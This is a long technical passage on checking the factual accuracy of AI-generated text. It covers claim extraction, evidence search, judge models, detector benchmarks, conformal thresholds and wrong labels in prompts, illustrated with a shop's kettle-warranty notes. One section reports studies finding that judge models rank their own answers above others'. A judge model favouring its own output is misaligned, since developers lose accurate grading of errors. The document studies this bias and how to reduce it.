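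Splitting a text into more claims doesn't always make the final verdicts more accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares FActScore's and VeriScore's extraction prompts, using the same small model to extract claims and the same verifier to check them. FActScore's prompt produced about 23 claims per text, and the final verdicts scored 65.5 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported items. VeriScore's prompt produced about 8 claims per text, and the verdicts scored 69.8. An extractor that the researchers trained to suit the verifier also produced about 8 claims and scored 71.8.

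Small claims can also omit the connection between facts. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate victory "solidified" his reputation. Evidence for the victory and the reputation doesn't establish that one led to the other. Similarly, the claim "the kettle has a 36-month warranty" leaves out a condition if the warranty applies only to customers who register the kettle.

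Current models extract claims accurately. In a study by Bouchard and colleagues, two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. All but one of the claims (99.8%) matched the source text. Thirteen of the matching claims made no sense without the surrounding text, and the extractor missed three claims.

The 99.8% figure measures how faithfully the claims were copied, not whether they are true. "The K200 kettle has a 36-month warranty" is a faithful extraction from the kettle note whether or not it is true. In the same experiments, only 65% to 79% of the claims were correct when compared with Wikipedia, depending on the model and the subject. A good extractor passes on false claims unchanged so that later steps can catch them.

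### Searching for evidence and judging it

To check a claim, FActScore searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and gives them to a judge model, which labels the claim true or false. Without the passages, ChatGPT as the judge accepted 82% of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT. With them, it accepted 48%, much closer to the 42.5% that humans accepted.

SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and allowed five searches per claim, which made it slow and expensive. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. The same study tested a simpler method, BAFE, that searches once per claim. BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of facts, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. Many of SAFE's search results were duplicates, and the extra text may have made the judge model less accurate.

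VeriScore also searches once, using the claim itself as the query. It reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results without opening the pages. To find out how often this is enough, Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from the snippets alone:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

Most inconclusive claims had some part that no snippet addressed. One such claim, from a separate set, was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The researchers searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it.

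Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one label, "unsupported". This is reasonable for comparing models, but readers can easily mistake "unsupported" for "false". Of the 144 claims here that would be labeled "unsupported", the snippets contradicted only nine, or 6%. *AgenticFinBench* found a similar gap between unsupported and false claims. A team should keep the two original labels separate so that it can correct contradicted claims and hold back inconclusive ones until someone finds better evidence.

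Evidence can also contain the same error as the claim. In a sample of 30 facts that annotators had marked unsupported, Min and colleagues found one that the model had copied from Wikipedia. According to the article, a film had won its director several awards, but a table on the same site listed one. Checking the kettle note could fail in the same way if the search covers old support tickets, and three tickets copied from one another are no stronger evidence than one. The safest rule is to list which sources count as evidence for each type of claim and to exclude the assistant's own earlier output. Open-web results need similar care because they may include AI-written pages.

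### Combining the verdicts

A FActScore is the share of a text's atomic facts that the chosen source supports. The kettle note has three checkable claims and one is supported, so it scores 33%. A model can raise its score by writing less, because omissions don't lower the score.

VeriScore therefore combines precision, P, with a measure of coverage, R:

P = supported claims / all claims

R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

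score = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the median number of claims that the tested models write for a given kind of prompt. With K = 20, a response with eight supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.8 (8/10) and a recall of 0.4 (8/20), so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.53. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this measure as its main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims. The measure favours long answers, even where a short one would do.

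Neither score is a good test for storing a note. A note with 19 true claims and a false warranty period has a FActScore of 95%. A stricter rule would accept a note only if every claim is supported, but it would reject too many accurate notes. If the checker has a 95% chance of passing each true claim, independently of the others, a note with 20 claims, all true, has only a 36% chance of passing.

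It is usually better to store only the supported claims. The shop would then keep the kettle's purchase date and lose both warranty claims. Some methods choose the cut-off for deleting claims to give a statistical guarantee about those that remain. The software should also record that the March 2028 date came from the 36-month figure. Otherwise, if it finds evidence only about the warranty period, it may correct the period and leave the wrong date in place.

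A checker that estimates averages well may still be poor at judging single claims. For ChatGPT's biographies, the best automatic version of FActScore gave an average score of 58.7%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. Yet Min and colleagues found that this version, built on a small Llama model, judged individual facts less accurately than ChatGPT did. It wrongly accepted about as many facts as it wrongly rejected, so the errors had little effect on the average, while ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. A developer who wants to filter notes therefore needs the error rates on individual claims, especially the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts.

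### Searching only when needed

Checking every claim separately repeats a lot of work, because many claims in a text are about the same person or product. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore by gathering evidence for whole sentences and having one trained model extract and judge the claims together.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when to search. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same entity and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If every rating in a group is high, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search for the group, briefly summarizes the results and uses the summary to judge every claim in the group. One search could cover both warranty claims in the kettle note.

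To teach this behaviour, Zheng and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the correct labels, had it produce worked examples, and kept 1,447 that passed their checks. The table compares the trained model, which has only 8 billion parameters, with earlier systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of responses whose claims people had labelled. The last column is the share of unsupported claims that each system accepted. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and one other.

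| System | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer has the best overall score and used far fewer searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The figures cover only claims that the software could match to one on the human list, so failing to extract a claim doesn't lower a system's macro-F1.

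The models without search did surprisingly well. GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro-F1 than FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore, all of which used GPT-4.1 in this test. But it accepted more unsupported claims than FActScore or VeriScore did. Search was therefore worthwhile for stored text, where accepting a false claim is usually worse than rejecting a true one.

Skipping searches did no harm on this benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence step, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per response and macro-F1 fell by about two points. But confidence did not reliably track accuracy. On the other benchmark, EAVer's verdicts matched the reference labels for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often look familiar and lead to vague searches, while obscure names lead to precise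 ones.

A shop has more reason to be cautious, because a model may have learned a lot about famous people and nothing about a product like the K200. Its system should always look up prices, dates and warranty periods, however confident the model is.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids unnecessary work by checking simple sentences whole. It finds the entities in a sentence and graphs the factual connections between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three steps apart, a judge model checks the whole sentence. Otherwise, the model checks each connection separately. If the evidence doesn't settle some connections, *ElementCheck* writes a fuller claim about them and searches again.

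With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck used 26 model calls and 21 searches per response, VeriScore used 45 calls and 34 searches, and SAFE used 125 calls and 94 searches. On sentences that both covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from unsupported ones. ElementCheck did better when the task also required telling contradicted sentences from inconclusive ones. Its accuracy averaged 57% across the three labels, compared with 52% for VeriScore and 33% for guessing.

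The second search made the largest difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They tested it with the graph-based sorting switched off:

| Evidence | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| 20 snippets | 97% | 11% | 80% |
| 10 snippets, then a second search for unsettled parts | 89% | 52% | 82% |

Doubling the number of snippets made the judge model more likely to accept unsupported sentences, perhaps because the extra text was mostly noise. A more specific question worked much better. The table also shows that overall accuracy reveals little when most sentences are supported, because a checker can be right 79% of the time and still miss five in six of the unsupported sentences. The 84.5% agreement reported for SAFE needs the same caution. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAFE averaged only 54%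 when supported and unsupported sentences counted equally, compared with 50% for a checker that accepts everything.

### The open web or a fixed document

Developers can check claims against the open web or a fixed document their organisation trusts. Web search covers almost any subject, but the results change, conflict and often don't address the claim. A fixed document covers less, but the results are clearer. Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia partly because it covers people well and rarely contradicts itself.

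Magomere and colleagues' results suggest that the evidence source can matter a lot. With VeriScore's openly available extractor, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported items) was 67% to 77% on biographies checked against Wikipedia, but only 52% to 53% on general chatbot answers checked with Google Search. The texts also covered different subjects, and the web tests required a verdict on a whole response, so the evidence source may not explain the whole gap.

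A complete document can also show that a claim is false by not mentioning it. If the shop's policy lists every extended warranty and the K200 isn't there, the kettle doesn't have one. Finding no mention of a claim on the web is only weak evidence against it. The same can be true of a single Wikipedia article. One of Min and colleagues' annotators marked a claim about a man's work for a newspaper as unsupported because his Wikipedia article didn't mention it, but the newspaper's article did.

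The usual procedure checks only the claims a text contains, so it can miss misleading omissions. Suppose the K200's warranty policy gives 24 months for home use and 12 for business use. The note "The K200 has a 24-month warranty" would pass, although it could mislead an office manager.

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested a remedy that splits the reference into claims and looks for each one in the answer. Given answers that contained only half of the reference's content, GPT-4.1 classified 16% as incomplete when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference required processing about a tenth more text. Splitting the answer worked well for answers that repeated popular misconceptions, with accuracies of 96% to 98% across four judge models.

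Zhang's labels count any omission as a fault, which is stricter than most shops would want. Checking in both directions makes most sense for short policies where every condition matters. The shop also has to check against the right version of the policy, since a kettle bought last year may have different terms from one bought today.

### When a hard test can replace a judge model

A judge model can misread evidence and has its own biases. For some claims, a developer can replace the judge with a hard test, which is a fixed procedure with a definite result. Wang and colleagues mention an early system, FacTool, that can run code as well as search for evidence.

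The warranty claim suits a hard test. Software can look up the K200 in the product database, find the 24-month warranty and compare it with the claimed 36 months. It can then add 24 months to the purchase date and reject March 2028. This works because the claim gives an exact value, an authoritative record gives the correct one, and a program can compare the two. Software can't check "The kettle is easy to clean" this way, because the claim gives no exact value and there is no authoritative record to compare it with.

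A hard test, such as looking up a record or running code, still depends on how it is set up. To check a claim about a kettle, a model may have to turn the sentence into a database query, and it could look up a similar kettle by mistake. The record itself may also be wrong. If the claim is that a piece of code works, running it tests only the inputs the developer tries.

Citations usually need two checks. A program can catch invented sources by confirming that the cited work exists and has the stated title and authors. A person or a judge model must then read the work to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The presence of a citation is not a sign of accuracy. In text from Perplexity's search-based assistant, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

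### What human reviewers add and miss

Human reviewers can settle some claims that software can't, for example by calling the manufacturer. They can also notice that two policy documents conflict, correct the policy itself, and judge which errors matter, whereas FActScore gives a wrong warranty period the same weight as a misspelled street name.

Careful human review is slow and costly. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked, and the biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model that wrote them. Two annotators who labelled the same facts agreed on 88% to 96% of them. When Song and colleagues gave three people the same 50 claims and search results, all three agreed on 82% of the claims. Human labels are therefore useful for judging automatic checkers, but they contain errors too.

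Reviewers also have to look at the evidence, and a warning label may not persuade them to. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants. Each asked a question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

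The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning of possible errors. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer. For some of them the button was optional, and the others had to click it before continuing. The rest had no way to check. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

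Every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether checking also helps people recognise correct answers. Those who chose to click may also have been more doubtful already. Even so, a banner reading "AI-generated, may contain errors" above the shop's saved notes would probably do little. A better review screen would put the policy's warranty line next to the claim and require the reviewer to compare them before approving the note.

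## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

Suppose the shop wants to screen its assistant's notes before saving them, and finds a detector with a published AUROC of 0.95. That figure measures how well the detector did on one collection of texts, with one method of deciding which were false. The shop needs to know how many false claims the detector would let into its saved notes, and how many true ones it would keep out.

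### Answers the model did not write

Many benchmarks supply a correct answer and a false one for each question, so nobody has to label new text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six collections. In four of the collections, both ready-made answers go into the prompt, and the model writes nothing itself. A detector that uses the model's activations can then pick up differences in wording between the answers instead of signs that the model is unsure.

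To measure how well a detector could do from wording alone, they added a control that compares the words in the answers without using the model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT is their own probe, which uses changes in activations between layers.

| Collection | Answers | Wording control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Ready-made | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
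| Legal | Ready-made | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | Ready-made | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Ready-made | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | Freely written | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | Freely written | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions instead of using ready-made ones, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They estimate that ready-made answers inflated scores by up to 0.43 on the four collections that supply them. Ready-made answers can also distort how detectors rank against each other. On HaluEval, DRIFT looks nearly perfect and SAPLMA almost useless, but the two tie on HaluBench.

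Both probes averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models. This is a good result, but the wording control reached 0.77, so wording may explain part of the probes' scores.

RAGTruth was much harder. According to the paper's summary, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. In the full results, however, a probe that measures how much activations vary over ten samples scored 0.78, and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39. The two probes that tied on HaluBench did no better than chance on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues reported higher scores on RAGTruth, but their data included business descriptions, which detectors could use as a shortcut. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, so it probably lacked that shortcut.

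The low scores for SelfCheckGPT are less convincing. The paper describes the extra samples as random, but according to its technical notes, all generation ran at temperature 0. At that setting the samples would normally be identical, leaving SelfCheckGPT no differences to detect.

### Grading by word overlap

Researchers who use freely written answers as a benchmark need a way to decide which of them are false. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference answer. The score is twice the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Researchers often count an answer as false if its score is below 0.3.

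Suppose the reference is "24 months". The answer "36 months" shares one word with it and scores 2/4, or 0.5, so it counts as correct. The answer "The K200 kettle comes with a warranty of 24 months from the date of purchase" shares two words and scores 4/17, or 0.24, so it counts as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this grading with grading by a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, on answers from two small open models to three sets of questions. The largest fall in AUROC under the judge's grading was for perplexity on one set of Mistral 7B's answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall because it divides the drop by the lower score, but relative to the original score the fall is 31%. Semantic entropy's average AUROC changed less, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

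Much of the inflation came from answer length. Word-overlap grading counts nearly all long answers as false, so any detector whose score rises with length appears more accurate. In one experiment, the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed none of the facts. Four rounds of duplication raised the AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length remained a useful signal under the better grading because false answers still tended to be longer. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A complicated detector is hard to justify if it can't clearly beat a word count. Length doesn't help in the kettle example, since "24 months" and "36 months" are equally long.

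### Judge models as graders

A judge model is a better grader than a word-overlap metric such as ROUGE, but it makes mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* had people label 200 answers, including many on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed. People agreed with 74% of the judge's "false" labels and 40% of ROUGE's. Both rates are probably higher on ordinary answers, because difficult cases were overrepresented in the sample.

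Judge models also tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did.

This bias is easy to overstate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that earlier measurements didn't separate this from bias. But quality can't explain all of the medical result, because the comparison holds the answer fixed and even the judges with the weakest answers favoured their own.

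A judge's bias towards its own text may depend on recognising that text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a fixed checklist of criteria did not remove the bias, and that the bias was stronger when the judge identified the text as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of free writing, which removes most stylistic clues. The preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

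Most of this work measures preferences between answers, so it doesn't establish how often a judge would approve a false warranty claim that it had written itself. The shop can still take precautions with little effort by removing author labels, using a judge from a different model family than its assistant, and comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Different tasks under one name

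In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare hallucination benchmarks by where their errors come from, which kinds of error their labels distinguish, and how much text a detector must mark. Some benchmarks collect errors from ordinary use, some insert them by hand, and some provoke them, for example by withholding the passage a question depends on. Some labels separate contradictions of the source from unsupported additions, while others record only whether there is an error.

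A detector's score can depend heavily on how much text is marked as false. In "The K200 has a 36-month warranty", one person might mark "36" as the error and another "36-month warranty". Belikova and Rykov took texts in which several people had marked the false passages, and scored each person's marks against the majority of the others. The average score was 0.29 out of 1 when the boundaries had to match exactly, and 0.65 when the score counted shared characters. A detector as good as a human annotator would therefore look poor on the first measure. In another comparison, the same prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the labels covered characters, words, entities or sentences.

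They propose a more lenient measure that gives full credit for marking any part of a false passage. They show that marking a single character in each false passage, which covers about 3% of the false text, still scores 1.00, so they recommend reporting the score together with a measure of overlap.

The labelling standard can change which method performs better. When any omission counted as a fault, Zhang found that rating answers as a whole worked better than splitting them into claims. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting answers into claims worked better for every judge model.

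In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues show how much such choices matter. They tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, whose inventors had all used different models, test questions and measures. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

Amatya and colleagues then trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each method and ran the same tests on all five versions. Only two gains over the original model were significant. One was an increase of 0.017 in one score. The other was the high precision of the version trained with a method called FAITH, which was an artifact of how little that version wrote. Its biographies were one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The training runs were smaller than the methods' original ones, so the methods may do better at full scale.

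Changes in measurement often moved the scores more than training did:

- Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.
- Regrading short answers with another judge model changed up to a third of the labels on one benchmark.
- Excluding responses that contained no claims raised FAITH's precision on general questions from 0.10 to 0.78.

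Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand to audit VeriScore, the claim checker they had used. Among the claims on which both agreed, 97% of those VeriScore had accepted were supported, and 65% of those it had rejected were unsupported. If VeriScore accepted half of these claims and rejected half, it accepted only about 4% of the unsupported ones. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, it accepted 50% of the unsupported claims. The two studies used different texts and human labels, and their results differ too much for a developer to assume that either rate will hold for a new system.

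### How many false claims remain

A developer who has measured a detector's error rates can estimate how it would affect a store of claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It would flag 135 claims, of which 40 are false and 95 are true. Deleting them all would leave 865 claims, 10 of them false. The share of false claims would fall from 5% to about 1.2%, but the store would lose 95 true claims.

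Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, a precision of 30%. The same detector would have a precision of 89% on a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false items, such as HaluEval or HaluBench. The table applies the same two rates to stores with different shares of false claims.

| False claims before | Flags that are right | False claims among those accepted | True claims flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
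| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 99 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 95 |
| 12% | 52% | 2.9% | 88 |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | 70 |

AUROC is the same in every row if the errors are of the same kind. The shop can't use it to find out which row applies, so someone has to label a random sample of the shop's own claims.

The shop's staff can look up the 135 flagged claims instead of deleting them, then keep the 95 true ones and correct the 40 false ones. This takes far less work than looking up all 1,000 claims, but the 10 false claims that the detector missed remain stored.

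A second detector with the same error rates would reduce those 10 to about 2 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two resampling methods tend to miss the same errors, so resampling followed by a comparison with the warranty policy would work better.

### The cost of reuse

Every threshold trades false claims stored against true claims lost. Let H be the harm from storing a false claim and L the cost of losing a true one. If a claim has probability p of being false, storing it causes an expected harm of pH, and rejecting it an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Rejecting is better when

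p > L / (L + H)

If keeping a false claim does as much harm as losing a true one, the shop should reject any claim that is more likely false than true. If it does 19 times as much harm, the shop should reject any claim with more than a 5% chance of being false.

Reuse increases H. Suppose each use of a false claim costs the shop one unit, and replacing a lost true claim takes a single lookup in the policy, which also costs one unit. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, at three thresholds. The error rates are invented but plausible.

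| Threshold | False claims stored | True claims lost | Cost at 3 uses per claim | Cost at 20 uses | Cost at 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 150 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Lenient (catches 50%, wrongly flags 2%) | 25 | 19 | **94** | 519 | 2,519 |
| Medium (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 10 | 95 | 125 | **295** | 1,095 |
| Strict (catches 94%, wrongly flags 30%) | 3 | 285 | 294 | 345 | **585** |

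The lenient check is enough for a note that the assistant rereads three times in one conversation, but a record that agents use a hundred times from a shared memory should go through the strict check, even though that check rejects 285 true claims. L, the loss from rejecting a true claim, stays at one unit here because the shop can save the answer after the first lookup. If staff had to repeat the lookup every time, L would also grow with reuse, and the case for a strict threshold would be weaker.

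The formula requires a probability, but most detector scores are not probabilities. To convert a SelfCheckGPT score of 0.4 into one, for example, the shop can take labelled claims with scores near 0.4 and calculate what fraction are false.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from labelled data and guarantees, under certain assumptions, how often an error will get through. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to systems that search up to three times before answering. The calculation has four steps:

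1. Collect answers from the system, split them into claims, and label each claim as supported or unsupported.
2. Score every claim. Rehman and Yeh multiply a retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and keep the highest product over all the documents.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or 0 if it has none. A threshold above this number would remove every unsupported claim from the answer.
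4. Sort the n recorded numbers from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable error rate.

Suppose the shop labels nine answers and wants a success rate of 80%. The threshold is then the number at position (9 + 1) × 0.8, or 8, in the sorted list. If the sorted numbers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.71, the threshold is the eighth, 0.52, and the software keeps only claims that score higher.

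The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 80%, that every claim left in a new answer is supported. If the new answer comes from the same process as the nine calibration answers, its number is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, and in eight of them it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee requires correct labels and exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. It also covers only the average over all answers, so the method could fail on most questions about kettles and still meet the target.

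In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the method met its targets almost exactly. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. With a target of 95%, filtering raised that share to between 96% and 97%, but it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. A store receives only the non-empty answers, so the share of them that is fully supported can fall below the target. For GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google searches, 72% of non-empty answers were fully supported at the 95% target. Raising the target from 80% to 95% lowered the share of remaining claims that were supported from 87% to 82%. The stricter threshold mostly produced more empty answers, and the relevance score was poor at separating supported from unsupported claims among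 the few that remained. On trivia questions, 95% of the same model's non-empty answers were fully supported.

The calibration sets were also small. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the threshold's position in the ranking, from lowest to highest, is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. The threshold is then the highest of the 30 numbers, so a single bad answer determines it. A larger set would make the threshold depend less on any one answer.

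Reuse can break the guarantee because it changes the process that produces new answers. Suppose the shop calibrates while its collection contains only policies. The false claim "The K200 has a 36-month warranty" partly resembles the real policy and scores 0.45, below the threshold of 0.52. Another false note about the same warranty passes, as the guarantee allows, and the shop adds it to the collection. When the assistant next repeats the claim, the search finds this note, which contains the same claim. The note's similarity to the claim is close to 1, and if its similarity to the question is 0.8, the claim's score rises to about 0.8, well above the unchanged threshold.

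Rehman and Yeh didn't test this situation, but it violates exchangeability, since answers written after the note entered the collection differ systematically from earlier ones. One stored note can also affect every later answer about the kettle. The false-alarm guarantee of Li and colleagues has the same problem, because it assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Recalibrating on recent answers helps only if people label them against the policy, because a judge model that can read the false note may label the claim as supported. The shop should also keep the assistant's own notes out of the documents it uses to compute the score.

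### A test for one's own system

A developer can test a detector with the shop's own data in the following way:

1. **Define an error.** Decide whether the detector judges claims or whole notes, which documents count as evidence, and what happens to claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

2. **Draw a random sample of the assistant's own text.** It should include every route by which the shop will reuse text, with the context the assistant really had. Inserted errors, such as changing 24 months to 36, are useful for checking that the software works, but they may be easier to detect than natural ones.

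3. **Label the sample without showing the detector's verdicts.** Two people should compare each claim with the evidence and discuss their disagreements. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims. A judge model can label more text once the shop has measured its errors against these labels.

4. **Separate the data for setting the threshold from the data for testing it.** The test set should come from later weeks and include products that the first set lacks. If the shop trains a probe, it needs a third set. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples.

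5. **Compare the detector with trivial rules.** These should include flagging long answers, flagging everything about one type of product, and a classifier that sees only the words. If the detector barely beats them, it has probably learned the same shortcut.

6. **Set the threshold from the cost of reuse, then count the results.** The useful figures are the share of false claims among those accepted and the number of true claims lost, reported separately for each route and for important details such as prices and dates. The sample has to be large enough. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, the shop has about 50 false claims to measure recall on, and a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

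7. **Keep checking accepted claims after launch.** If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and find no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are false. It should repeat the check at regular intervals and whenever the model, the policies or the contents of the store change.

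## How a false statement in a prompt affects the next answer

A false statement in the context doesn't always produce a false answer. If the assistant reads both an old ticket that gives 36 months and the policy that gives 24, it may well follow the policy. A false answer is most likely when the model has little other information, or when several false statements agree with each other. A shop that knows which of its saved text is used under those conditions can focus its checks on that text.

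### Wrong labels in worked examples

Most early experiments used classification, in which a model picks a label from a short list. Suppose the shop's software sorts messages into "warranty", "refund" and "delivery". The prompt contains some demonstrations, each a message followed by its label, and then a new message. A researcher can make a demonstration false by changing its label, then measure how much accuracy falls.

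Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that models score almost as well when the demonstrations in a prompt have random labels as when they have correct ones. They tested six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Mislabelled demonstrations still showed the model which labels existed, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. Replacing the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points for several of the models.

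However, in a task with two labels, about half of random labels are right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, some models kept nearly all the benefit of demonstrations, but the classification score of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, fell by nearly 10%.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used a harsher test. They changed the labels consistently, as if every "warranty" message became "refund" and every "refund" message became "delivery", and gave the models up to 40 demonstrations. At 40, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were wrong. GPT-J also chose the wrong label that fit the pattern about twice as often as it had without demonstrations, so it was copying the errors.

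The two studies agree about GPT-J, but their main results look very different for several reasons. Min and colleagues averaged over many models, including one trained specifically to learn from demonstrations, which lost less than a point. Some of their other models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Halawi and colleagues corrected for each model's general preference for certain labels, which makes such losses easier to see. Min and colleagues also found that the number of demonstrations hardly mattered, but they did not run that test on GPT-J in classification, where wrong labels had done the most harm.

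Halawi and colleagues then looked for where in the computation the errors arise. They applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In GPT-J, correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with incorrect ones. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37% to 48%, and lowered it with correct labels only from 66% to 64%. The gain was less than three points in GPT2-XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX, so GPT-J shows the effect unusually clearly.

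Much of the copying happens in a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in the late layers attend to the labels of similar demonstrations and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correct demonstrations and its accuracy with incorrect ones. It had almost no effect on accuracy when the demonstrations were correct.

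### Newer models and similar examples

Both studies tested models far weaker than those in use today, but later work on small open models supports parts of each. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correct demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.5% to 79.3%. Demonstrations with reversed labels never made the model use the labels in their reversed sense. On one dataset, even reversed demonstrations raised accuracy to 72%, from 41% without demonstrations, presumably because they showed the model what the task was.

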